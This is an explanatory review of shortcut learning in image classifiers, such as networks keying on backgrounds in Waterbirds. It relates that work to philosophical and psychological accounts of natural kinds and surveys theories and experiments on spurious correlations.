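# Shortcut learning and category structure in image classifiers

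## What it would mean for a classifier to track a kind

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and names a category, such as "cow", "mug" or "pneumonia". Nearly all current classifiers are deep neural networks, which consist of many simple connected units and learn from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. Shortcut learning is the tendency of such programs to reach right answers in a way nobody intended, for instance by detecting grass when the task was to detect cows. Category structure is what makes things members of the same category, which may be their appearance, anatomy, descent or use. A classifier tracks the kind "cow" if its answers follow what makes something a cow, even when the appearance or surroundings of the cows in its training pictures would suggest a different answer.

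Image classifiers do very well on standard tests. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, report that a network named AlexNet won a yearly competition in 2012. After training on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images, it sorted 50,000 new ones into 1,000 categories with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the best program of the year before. An answer counted as right if the true category was among the program's top five guesses. By 2023 the best networks had an error rate below 1%. But the error rate doesn't show which features of a photograph a program responds to, and a program can label a thousand cows correctly by responding to the grass around them.

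### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A deep network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on one number. Each layer therefore produces a list of numbers, and the list produced just before the network assigns a label is called the embedding. In common networks, the embedding contains hundreds or thousands of numbers.

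The network then computes a label from the embedding z. For each category k, it computes a score s_k = w_k · z + b_k, where w_k is a list of weights and b_k is a constant. It turns the scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j), and outputs the category with the highest probability. Two pictures with the same embedding therefore always get the same label, however different they look to a person, and this last step cannot recover a distinction that was lost before the embedding.

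Engineers train a network by running labelled pictures through it and adjusting its weights, a little at a time, to lower a quantity called the loss. The loss for a picture is usually −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the picture's label, y. It is about 0.1 when p_y is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p_y is 0.1. Because the loss depends only on this probability, two networks that give the same probabilities to the same labels have the same loss, even if one responds to the animal and the other to the ground under it. As Wichmann and Geirhos put it, a network learns from the training data alone which features of the input, and which combinations of them, are relevant to the task.

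### Shortcuts and surface cues

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) groups a scattered set of failures under one name and illustrates them with a toy case. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other places, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify by location.

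At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Testing on more pictures of the same sort can't tell these rules apart. A test with the shapes moved rules out location, and a test with random sizes rules out counting pixels. Geirhos and colleagues therefore arrange decision rules as nested sets. Only some of all possible rules fit the training pictures, only some of those also work on new pictures from the same source, and only some of those still work when conditions change. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change in ways that leave the category unchanged, so it drops out at the last step.

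The same thing happens with medical images as with the stars and moons. Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others.

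What counts as a shortcut depends on what people wanted from the program. Geirhos and colleagues say explicitly that the intended rule depends on who is judging. The network that relied on location would have satisfied someone who needed a program to report which corner of a picture was occupied.

There is still no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) identifies three in use: a feature that gives high accuracy on familiar data but fails when the data change, a feature whose link with the label is not causal, and a brittle feature that an adversary can exploit with small alterations. A feature can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. For example, if every cow a classifier was ever shown stood on grass, grass would meet the second definition but not the first, because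 it would never fail despite having no causal link with the label.

Their own proposal compares two features at a time. For example, the task might be to say whether a handwritten digit, printed in red or green, is below five. The first score, S_colour, uses pairs of pictures that differ in colour but fall on the same side of five. It is the fraction of pairs to which the program gives matching answers, minus the fraction with matching labels. The second score, S_digit, is computed in the same way from pairs that have the same colour but fall on opposite sides of five. The shortcut bias towards colour is (S_digit − S_colour) / 2. A program that goes only by colour gives different answers for every pair in the first set, where the labels match, so S_colour is −1. It gives matching answers for every pair in the second set, where the labels differ, so S_digit is 1 and the bias is 1. A program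 that goes by the digit scores 0 on both, so its bias is 0.

A surface cue is a visible property, such as colour, texture or background, that can vary without changing what the thing is. Whether relying on one is a mistake depends on the category. Texture is the right evidence for marble, and about the only evidence in a photograph that a piece of cloth is woven and not knitted. Geirhos and colleagues grant that texture is often enough to sort objects correctly, but they see a problem when a program treats it as the whole definition, as when a network labels a picture of a cat with elephant skin "elephant". An experimenter who finds that a classifier responds to texture has therefore shown only that it uses a surface cue. To demonstrate a shortcut, the experimenter must also change the conditions while keeping the category the same, and show that the classifier then makes errors.

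### What a kind can be

A kind is a category whose members share an underlying structure, origin or causal mechanism, not just an appearance. Gold is a kind, and on most accounts so are tigers, but white things are not. *Categories and induction in young children* (Gelman and Markman, 1986) traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who noted in 1843 that some categories are remarkably rich in shared properties. Giraffes share a diet, a gestation period, a life expectancy and many other properties that a casual observer could not see, and biologists have not yet identified them all.

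In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that what makes something gold or water is its hidden structure. Gold is the element with atomic number 79. Fool's gold has the colour and shine of gold but is a compound of iron and sulphur, so it was never gold, even when nobody could tell the difference. Appearance helps people find members of a kind, but it doesn't determine membership. Gelman and Markman use the example of the whale, which is shaped like a fish and lives where fish live but is a mammal.

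Defining kinds by hidden structure works better in chemistry than in biology. Gelman (2025) points out in *Childhood Essentialism* that no inner property is identical in all members of a species; biologists tell species apart at the level of interbreeding populations. The philosopher Richard Boyd offered an account that fits biology better, in which a kind is a cluster of properties that occur together because some causal mechanism keeps them together. In cattle, these properties include horns, hooves, a four-chambered stomach and a certain build, and they are kept together by common descent, interbreeding and a shared course of growth. No single property is required, so a cow without horns is still a cow.

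The difference between these accounts matters in practice for a classifier that has only images. A mechanism of the sort Boyd describes tends to produce several visible features together, so a cow's overall appearance is good evidence of its kind. Hidden structure need not produce any visible features, so a gold bar and a gold-plated one can look the same in a photograph.

It is harder to say what makes something a mug. Gelman and Markman remark that nobody expects a science of chairs or socks, because there is no store of undiscovered facts about them. An artifact's kind seems to depend on its use or on what its maker meant it to be, and these can differ. A mug that has held pencils since the day someone bought it was still made to be a mug. Asplin (1998), in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, cites a contrast from the psychologists Douglas Medin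 and Edward Shoben. People still call a straightened banana a banana, but they see a straightened boomerang as a stick. She adds that the distinction between natural kinds and artifacts is not sharp, since complicated inventions such as cars and computers do have sciences of their own. For simple tools, though, shape is closely tied to kind, because the tool's shape is what makes it work. A classifier that relies on shape may therefore come closer to tracking the kind with mugs than with metals.

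### How people weigh kind against look

Psychologists have tested whether people give more weight to kind than to appearance, and two designs from the 1980s have shaped the field. Gelman and Markman made 20 sets of three pictures. In one set, four-year-olds saw a tropical fish, a dolphin, and a shark that looked much more like the dolphin. The experimenter named them "fish", "dolphin" and "fish", and said that the tropical fish stayed underwater to breathe while the dolphin popped above the water. Then she asked how the shark breathed. A child who went by looks would say that it popped above the water, like the dolphin.

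The children based their answers on category 68% of the time. Undergraduates, who were asked harder questions about the same pictures, did so 86% of the time. In one control group, children saw only the shark and heard no facts about the other animals. They were right 53% of the time, which is about chance, so they did not already know the answers. In a second control group, the experimenter called the shark a "dolphin", so that its name matched its appearance, and children drew the expected inference 88% of the time. Appearance therefore had some influence, but no child in the main group followed it consistently, while 37% consistently followed the category.

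Gelman and Markman tested whether the children were only matching words by using different names for members of one category, such as "rabbit" and "bunny". The children chose by category 63% of the time, which is above chance but not far from the 57% found when children chose a coloured dot for each picture, a task where category is irrelevant. A further study gives better evidence that children discriminate between properties. When asked about weight and other properties that depend on an object's size or form, children chose by category only 49% of the time, no more than chance. Most of them did not treat the name as a guide to every property, although four of the 20 did.

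In the main study the experimenter said "fish" aloud, so no child had to work out from the picture that the shark was a fish. Gelman stresses in her 2025 review that children draw subtle inferences from a category when they are told it, but mostly rely on appearance, especially shape, when they have to sort unfamiliar things themselves. An image classifier always has to sort for itself. The 68% is evidence about how people use a category once they have it, and it would be unfair to expect a classifier to match it from pixels alone.

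In an experiment published in 1989, Frank Keil removed the hint in the name and altered the object itself. He told children stories in which doctors changed an animal until it looked like another. JoVE's *Categories and inductive inferences*, a teaching video about the study, retells one in which a raccoon ends up black with a white stripe and has implanted glands that make it smell like a skunk. In other stories, the doctors changed artefacts. In JoVE's script for one of these, they saw off a coffeepot's handle and spout, cut a window in it, attach a little stick and fill it with bird food. The children then had to say what the thing was now. An answer scored 1 if the child thought it had become the new thing, 2 if the child could not decide, and 3 if the child thought it was still the old one.

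Children of every age judged that the altered artefacts had changed identity. With animals, the youngest tended to say that the raccoon had become a skunk, while nine-year-olds mostly said that it was still a raccoon. Asplin estimated the average scores from Keil's graphs and ran a version of the experiment with 15 seven-year-olds, 15 ten-year-olds and 15 adults. The table compares her results with Keil's.

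| Participants | Living things | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| Keil, kindergarten (about 5½) | 1.75 | 1.4 |
| Keil, second grade (about 7½) | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Keil, fourth grade (nearly 10) | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Asplin, seven-year-olds | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Asplin, ten-year-olds | 1.35 | 1.02 |
| Asplin, adults | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The contrast between animals and artefacts reappeared in Asplin's older groups, but the scores were far lower, and even adults leaned towards saying that the animal had changed. She suspects that the interview method explains the lower scores, because Keil's interviewers challenged simple answers and often told the children what parents or babies the animal had, whereas she kept to a fixed script. Her participants held on to kind more firmly when asked what babies the animal would have, with adults averaging 2.27 on the same scale. Eight of the 45 consistently said that the animal was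 now the new thing but that its young would be the old one. People do put kind above appearance, but how firmly depends a good deal on whether they are asked for a name or for a biological consequence.

The usual explanation of these findings is psychological essentialism, which Medin and Andrew Ortony set out in 1989 and Gelman developed in a 2003 book. It holds that people believe certain categories have an underlying reality beneath their appearance, such as something inside a tiger that makes it a tiger. People need not know what that something is, so Gelman calls the essence a placeholder. She says that essentialism is a claim about people's beliefs, not about the world. These beliefs are often false. For example, she reports that most Americans accept the false statement that two people of one race are always genetically more alike than two people of different races.

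Essentialism also doesn't fully explain how people categorise. In *Child categorization*, Gelman and Meyer (2010) argue that commonsense theories and similarity both contribute from early on. Researchers who test machines have begun to build on this work. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) draw on essentialism and both of these experiments as background and compare people with vision-language models, which learn from images and text. Agreement with people is worth measuring, but it doesn't establish that a model is right about kinds, because people can share the same mistakes.

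### Three questions about a cow

For any classifier, we need to find out whether it uses the object or its setting, whether its category extends to members unlike those in the training pictures, and whether it classifies by kind or by appearance when the two conflict.

A classifier might learn "cow" from photographs of black-and-white dairy cattle in meadows. If it still labels one of those cows "cow" on a beach, the label depends on something about the animal rather than on the grass. That could be the black-and-white patches. A classifier that relies on the patches would pass the beach test but fail on a Highland cow, a shaggy reddish breed missing from the training photographs.

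A better classifier might correctly label Highland cattle, a breed unfamiliar to it, because it responds to the animal's build: a heavy trunk on four legs, a long muzzle and horns. But it would also label a cow-shaped ceramic mug "cow", because the mug has all of these features. Its category is broad enough to include an unfamiliar breed but is still defined by shape.

A correct label does not show that a classifier tracks the kind. A program might correctly label a ceramic mug shaped like a cow only because it stood on a kitchen table beside a kettle. Finding out what a classifier has learned therefore requires varying setting, familiarity and kind separately.

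### Where the labels come from

Training and testing a classifier both require correct answers decided in advance, and for most collections of photographs, people decided them by looking at the pictures. For ImageNet, for example, researchers gathered pictures from the web and paid online workers to confirm that each one showed the category in question. A worker who has to say whether a picture shows a cow cannot check the animal's anatomy or parentage. The label therefore depends on how the picture looks to that worker, and a classifier trained to match such labels is trained to match people's visual judgement. If workers accept pictures of china cows as "cow", then "cow" is the correct answer for a china cow when the loss is calculated.

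This affects the formal definitions too. Li and colleagues define a core feature as one that has the same value for any two pictures with the same true label and different values for any two pictures with different true labels. With labels of this sort, a particular look could meet that definition.

Still, labels assigned from photographs reflect some knowledge of kinds, because the people who draw up the list of categories already have that knowledge. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that classifies whales as mammals. Workers labeled the images by looking at them, but zoologists had already settled which categories they could use.

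Some image labels are based on evidence from outside the image. For example, a dermatologist photographs a mole and sends a sample to a pathologist, who examines the cells and reports whether it is melanoma. The photograph's label then depends on cells that the photograph does not show. Similarly, a DNA test can provide the species labels for photographs of two butterflies that look alike. Because such labels can contradict appearance, researchers can use them to see what a classifier does when appearance is misleading.

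Labels from tests such as biopsies do not protect against shortcuts. The loss rewards agreement with a biopsy in the same way as agreement with a paid worker, and a classifier that recognised the clinic could do well on either. If a camera cannot record any difference between two species of butterfly, a classifier that tells them apart from photographs must be responding to something other than the butterflies, such as the place where the photographer worked.

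## Why training can favour surface cues

A network that recognises the clinic and a network that recognises melanoma can have the same loss on every training photograph. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis. The rule that the trained network follows then depends on the learner's own tendencies, which come from the arrangement of its layers, its starting weights and the procedure that adjusts them.

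More images help only if a rule based on the animal and a rule based on its background would label them differently, as with cows on a beach. Real collections usually contain a few such exceptions, so the two rules don't fit the data equally well, and one can work out which cue is more reliable.

### An ideal learner with cows and camels

Suppose half the images in a collection show cows and half show camels. The background matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 95% of images. The visible body indicates the right animal in 92%, because in the rest the animal is far away or partly hidden. Among cows and among camels, the two cues are wrong independently of each other. The table shows what to expect in 1,000 images, both in this case and if the body indicates the right animal in 98% of images.

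| Which cue is right | Body right in 92% | Body right in 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 874 | 931 |
| Only the background | 76 | 19 |
| Only the body | 46 | 49 |
| Neither | 4 | 1 |

If the body cue is 92% reliable and an image seems to show a cow's body on sand, the odds of "cow" are (0.92/0.08) × (0.05/0.95) = 0.605, or a probability of 0.38. This matches the table, where the cues disagree in 122 images and the body is right in 46 of them. An ideal learner, meaning one that knows all these frequencies and always picks the more likely animal, therefore answers "camel". It follows the background whenever the cues disagree and is right 95% of the time overall, compared with 92% for a rule that uses only the body.

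If the same learner then classifies photographs with random backgrounds, its accuracy falls to 50%, while the body-only rule stays at 92%. A better training procedure would not have helped, because the background was the better cue in the training images. Learning the body-only rule would have required different images or advance information that backgrounds would change.

With the 98% cue, the odds of "cow" rise to (0.98/0.02) × (0.05/0.95) = 2.58, a probability of 0.72, so the ideal learner answers "cow". A network that still answers "camel" is less accurate even on images like the training ones, getting 95% right instead of 98%. It relies on the background, which is the easier cue to learn but the less accurate one. There are several theories of what makes one cue easier to learn than another.

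### Simplicity bias

One proposal is that training tends to find simple rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes using that feature. If all the positive examples have high values on a feature and all the negative ones have low values, one cut separates them. If positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, separating them takes four cuts, so the feature is more complex.

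The researchers trained networks on examples described by 50 numbers. Any one of the numbers was enough to classify every example correctly, but one needed only a single threshold to separate the classes, while each of the others needed four. To see which numbers a trained network used, the researchers shuffled some of them between examples, which broke their link with the label. Shuffling the simple number lowered accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex numbers together did not change accuracy, even with 249 complex numbers and one simple one. When the researchers removed the simple number, the networks reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn to use the complex ones.

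In one experiment, each training image had a handwritten digit above a small photograph, and a zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Both cues predicted the label perfectly, so the training data left the choice between them underdetermined. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

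Shah and colleagues also tested a case close to the second cow example. They combined a simple feature that predicted the correct label 95% of the time with complex features that always did. Small networks still relied on the simple feature alone and got about 95% of new examples right. They scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training examples, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning the complex features. A few training photos of cows on beaches may therefore do little to change what a network learns.

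The researchers proved that, in networks with one hidden layer between input and output, training on a similar, simplified dataset puts nearly all the weight on the simple feature. But they only hypothesised that the spurious features in real photographs are simple. Nobody has counted how many cuts it takes to separate grass from sand, or a cow's body from a camel's, in the space of all possible pixel values. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work used partly artificial images because it had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They give a rigorous account of the bias, again for networks with one hidden layer.

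A bias towards simplicity can also do harm without any obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that this bias can disadvantage one of two equally large groups of images only because that group is more complex for the network. Balancing cows and camels across backgrounds would not remove such a difference in complexity.

### Predictivity and availability

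Other things besides simplicity can make a cue easy to learn. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is the probability that the feature alone gives the right label, such as 95% for the background in the cow example. Availability covers whatever makes a network more likely to use the feature than its predictivity would justify.

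The researchers built artificial datasets in which they could set each property separately. Every example starts with two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut feature and one for the core feature, and a procedure turns these into an input of 100 numbers. They can make a feature more available by multiplying its contribution to the input, which they call amplification, or less available by passing it through extra nonlinear steps that a network must undo.

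They measure a network's reliance on the shortcut by comparing how closely its answers follow each feature over a grid of test points. They then subtract the reliance of the ideal classifier for the same data, because some reliance on a shortcut can be statistically correct. The remainder is the shortcut bias. A network that followed the background would have zero bias in the first cow example, where the ideal learner does the same, and a positive bias in the second.

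When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. In one set of tests, the core feature predicted the correct label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut was 64 times as strong in the input. The bias was larger in networks with more layers, and larger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear networks, which only compute weighted sums.

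Hermann and colleagues support the last finding with a proof. They show that changing a feature's availability produces no bias in a linear network. A network with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger a·μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance from the boundary to the average example of a class, measured in standard deviations. A predictivity of 95% corresponds to a μ of about 1.64, and 98% to about 2.05. By this formula, the network in the second cow example would be more sensitive to the background than to the body if the background's amplification were more than about 1.25 times the body's.

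That figure may not hold for photographs, because the proof covers only very wide two-layer networks, assumes that the examples of each class lie close together, and approximates part of the calculation. The difference between the two features also appears only in the ninth derivative of the quantity under study, so the theorem is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

In images, a cue's availability may come partly from its area. The researchers drew a circle and a square, coloured each according to one of the hidden numbers, and varied their sizes. ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers, relied more on the larger shape, even when it was the less predictive one. Backgrounds and textures cover much of a typical photograph, which may be why networks so often use them. ResNet-18 also relied on backgrounds more than an ideal classifier would in Waterbirds,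 a collection in which most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. Area is probably not the whole explanation, because removing the colour from the backgrounds also made the network better at recognising water birds in front of land and land birds in front of water.

### Which patterns a network learns first

A training step on one image also changes the network's output for others. A step on a picture of a cow in a meadow might raise the "cow" score a lot for other meadow pictures and only slightly for a cow on a beach. The neural tangent kernel is a table of these influences, with a row and a column for each training image. Each entry is a sum over all the network's weights, where each weight contributes the product of its effects on the outputs for the two images.

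We can calculate from this table a set of patterns that training learns independently of one another, such as "high for meadows, low for deserts". Each pattern is called an eigenvector, or an eigenfunction when it covers all possible images, and its eigenvalue λ determines how fast training learns it. In very wide networks, the table hardly changes during training. If the loss is the squared error, the fraction of a pattern's error left after time t is exp(−ηλt), where η is the size of the training steps. When ηt is 0.5, a pattern with λ = 10 has less than 1% of its error left, while a pattern with λ = 1 still has 61%.

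Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that shortcuts are the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. They prove that, for linear networks and data that form round clusters of different sizes, patterns tied to large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner. The cow example would have four clusters, with cows on grass making up 47.5% of the images and cows on sand 2.5%.

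Large clusters also keep more influence after training. If the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight for a cluster is π/(v + π), where π is its share of the images and v is the average variance within clusters. With v = 0.1, cows on grass get a weight of 0.83 and cows on sand get 0.20. With v = 0.001, the weights are almost equal, at 0.998 and 0.96. The imbalance therefore depends on the spread of images within each cluster, and it disappears under the very small spread that Hermann and colleagues assumed. The right angles are also a simplification, because cows on grass and cows on sand have the same sort of body, so their centres should lie closer together.

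These weights minimise the average squared error among all linear rules, so they are not evidence that a linear network relies on the majority pattern more than the best linear rule for the data would. This part of the theory is therefore closer to the first cow example, where the data themselves favour the background, than to the second.

Work by Lim and colleagues also shows that the drive for a wide margin cannot be the only cause of shortcuts. This drive arises because the usual loss keeps falling as a network pushes correctly labelled examples further from the boundary, and Aahlad Puli and colleagues argued in 2023 that it was a main cause. Lim and colleagues prove that a very strong penalty on large outputs, which counteracts the drive, leaves a linear network with the same balance between features as training on squared error. Large clusters still dominate under this penalty.

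For ResNet-18, the evidence comes from measurements rather than a proof. The researchers scored how well a set of labels lines up with the top patterns, and compared the true labels with "shortcut labels", which they chose by hand after looking at the network's own predictions. Unsurprisingly, given that choice, the predictions matched the shortcut labels slightly better. After 1,000 training steps, the shortcut labels scored higher by only 0.015 on Waterbirds and 0.020 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The difference was 0.098 for a small network trained on coloured digits. The printed spread across five runs on Waterbirds is 0.045, three times the difference, although the spread was below 0.01 with two other loss functions.

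Two further results limit what we can infer from this score. In the first, the training images were photographs of dogs and cats whose colour correlated with the label. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied on the colour shortcut, while one pretrained on ImageNet, which includes dogs and cats, relied more on the true labels, and the score reversed. How easy a cue is to learn therefore depends on what the network has already learned. In the second, the researchers made the birds in Waterbirds 40% smaller. The network's predictions then followed the background most closely, yet the background scored lower than the true labels throughout. The network had started by classifying every bird as a land bird, because most were, and this first shortcut masked the background shortcut in the score.

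### Training images as players in a game

The kernel analysis treats the patterns as fixed, but in most networks they change during training. Li and colleagues, whose score for shortcut bias compares pairs of coloured digits, model that change with evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how strategies spread in a population. In their model, each training image is a player with two strategies, adjusting the weights through the core feature or through the shortcut. Its payoff is the fall in its own loss. More images adopt the strategy with the higher payoff, and occasionally an image switches at random.

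In this model, the outcome depends on how many images the network processes before each change to its weights. If it processes the whole collection at once, the core strategy has the advantage only when more than half the images already follow it, and the shortcut eventually becomes dominant. If it processes small random batches, a few images that follow the core feature sometimes land in the same batch and reinforce one another, so under the model's conditions the core strategy becomes dominant instead.

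The researchers tested this on digits where colour matched the label 90% of the time. After training on the whole collection at once, the images' effects on the weights still separated by colour, and accuracy on new images of the same sort was 97.10%. After training with batches of 128, the effects separated by digit, and accuracy was 98.06%. A rule based only on colour would have scored about 90%, so both networks must have used the digits to a large extent.

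The model assumes that each image has exactly two features and that the network already contains a separate part for each. In a check on one small network, three units in the last hidden layer responded to the digit and one to the colour. A photograph of a cow has many overlapping features, and a large network may not separate them so neatly. Small batches alone are also not enough to prevent shortcut learning. Lim and colleagues also used batches of 128 for their photographs, and their ResNet-18 still mislabelled most of the water birds pictured against land.

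### Applying the definitions to a cow on sand

The theories also disagree about what a shortcut is. Hermann and colleagues define it as a feature that is more available but less predictive than another. In the first cow example, the background is more predictive than the body, so it would not count as a shortcut, even though a learner that relies on it does no better than guessing once backgrounds become random. In the second example, the background would count if it is also the more available feature.

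Li and colleagues require a core feature to match the true label in every image. In the cow examples, the body indicates the right animal in only 92% or 98% of images, so neither example has a core feature in their sense, and their main theorems, which assume one, do not apply. They also prove that any classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut, but they do this by treating the classifier's own answers as the feature. A classifier that failed only on a few blurred photographs would therefore have a shortcut by definition, whether or not it responded to the background, the coat or any other nameable feature.

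All of these theories work best when someone has listed the features in advance, such as a colour and a digit. Nobody has a complete list for a photograph of a cow. Researchers also can't read the availability of grass or of a cow's build directly from the pixels, so they have to estimate it by changing the images and observing how the network's answers change.

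## Experiments that alter the training data

Researchers can alter the training data by choosing a spurious feature, one that accompanies a category in the training images but isn't tied to it elsewhere, and setting how often the two appear together. They train a network on these images in the usual way, then test it on images where the link no longer holds. Because they built the link, they know to suspect it if accuracy drops.

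Colored MNIST is a simple example, made up of coloured handwritten digits like the red and green ones described earlier. If the link between colour and label is reversed in the test, a network that relies on colour will get most of the answers wrong. Coloured digits are very different from photographs of animals, though, and much of the research uses a dataset made from real pictures.

### How Waterbirds was made

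Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset from two older collections, one of bird photographs and one of scenes. The bird photographs came with species names and an outline of each bird. The researchers cut out each bird and pasted it onto a background of either water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labelled seabirds, such as gulls and puffins, and waterfowl, such as mallards, as "water bird", and all other species as "land bird". In the training images, 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background.

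The two labels and two backgrounds make four groups.

| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Land birds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Water birds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Water birds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

The group sizes come from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), which assigns them to the wrong birds. The table uses the assignment from Sagawa and colleagues, who report that the smallest group is the 56 water birds on land.

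In the test images, half the birds of each type appear on each background. Researchers measure accuracy in each group and report both the average and the worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any group. The average is weighted by the groups' shares of the training images, so it estimates how the network would do on more images like those. It can stay high even when the network does badly on a small group. A network that mislabelled 40% of water birds on land and nothing else would still average 99.5%.

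Sagawa and colleagues took ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of ResNet-18, already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further on Waterbirds. It eventually labelled every training image correctly, including the exceptions. On the test images its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. Like Shah and colleagues' small networks, it had apparently memorised many of the exceptions. When the researchers stopped training after one pass through the training images, the average was 93.8% and the worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. A rule that used only the background would average 95%, with a worst-group accuracy of 0%, so the network was close to that rule early in training.

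Another method, group DRO, reduces the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. With ordinary settings, it raised worst-group accuracy only to 76.9%. A network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group, so the method has little left to reduce. A strong penalty on large weights prevented this perfect fit, and group DRO then reached 84.6%. Ordinary training with the same penalty reached only 21.3%.

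### Retraining only the last layer

A network could misclassify water birds in a forest because its embedding contains too little information about the bird, or because its last layer gives that information too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues found a simple way to distinguish these two causes.

They first trained a ResNet-50 on the skewed images as usual, then discarded its last layer and froze the others. They ran a separate set of images, with equal numbers from each of the four groups, through the frozen layers and fitted a new last layer to the resulting embeddings. They repeated the fit ten times on different balanced selections and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, which is unsurprising for a network that no longer uses a cue that is right 95% of the time.

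The fixed layers give each image the same embedding before and after this procedure. If the embeddings had contained only information about the background, no last-layer weights could have done better than chance in all four groups at once. The embeddings must therefore have contained information about the bird, and the old last layer gave it too little weight. A network can thus encode a core feature, one that belongs to the object and stays tied to its category, and still make little use of it.

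The new last layer also raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA, from 46.9% to 88.3%. The task there is to recognise blond hair, and only 1% of the training images show blond men.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks, without retraining them, on images of the birds against plain grey. A network trained with the usual 95% match between bird and background had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on normal backgrounds and 93.7% on grey. A network trained with no exceptions to this match scored 38.4% and 94%. So even that network could recognise the birds when the background was not misleading.

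In the same experiment, a network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 75.2% on normal backgrounds, hardly better than the 73.8% of the network trained on the skewed images. The network trained on grey backgrounds can't have learned the link between birds and backgrounds from Waterbirds, because its training images didn't include the normal backgrounds. It may have kept some associations from ImageNet, or the unfamiliar scenery may have disrupted its predictions. A low worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a network learned the shortcut the experimenter planted.

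The researchers also reused Shah and colleagues' images, which place a digit above a second picture. When the digit always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%, but a new last layer could still recover the second picture's category with high accuracy if that picture was another digit or a piece of clothing. For cars and trucks, high accuracy required some training images in which the digit didn't match the label, though 1% was enough. On Colored MNIST, the digit could also be recovered from networks whose worst-group accuracy had been 0%. Shah and colleagues were right about what the networks' answers depended on, but the embeddings also contained information that the answers didn't use.

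### What pretraining contributes

The ResNet-50 could have learned about birds from ImageNet before it trained on Waterbirds. To check this, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, fitted a new last layer to a ResNet-50 that had trained on ImageNet but not on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% after training on Waterbirds. For a stronger network trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which includes many of the Waterbirds species as categories, the figures were 94% and 94.3%.

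The network therefore already had most of what the last-layer experiment recovered before it was trained on the skewed images. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main measure of how well networks learn features. Networks that started from random weights were not competitive on it. The experiments with digits are better evidence that training on skewed data can itself teach a core feature, but those images are much simpler.

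By contrast, *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) gives a theoretical analysis of a two-layer network that quickly learns the spurious feature but makes almost no progress on the core feature. Training a new last layer on such a network would recover little of the core feature.

Izmailov and colleagues found that most of the benefit of group DRO comes from a better last layer, even though the method trains the whole network. On Waterbirds, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 90.6%, against 68.8% for ordinary training. After they retrained the last layer of each network, group DRO scored 90.0% and ordinary training 91.1%. For ordinary training of the same architecture, Sagawa and colleagues reported 60.0% and Kirichenko and colleagues 74.9%, so small differences between methods in separate papers don't mean much.

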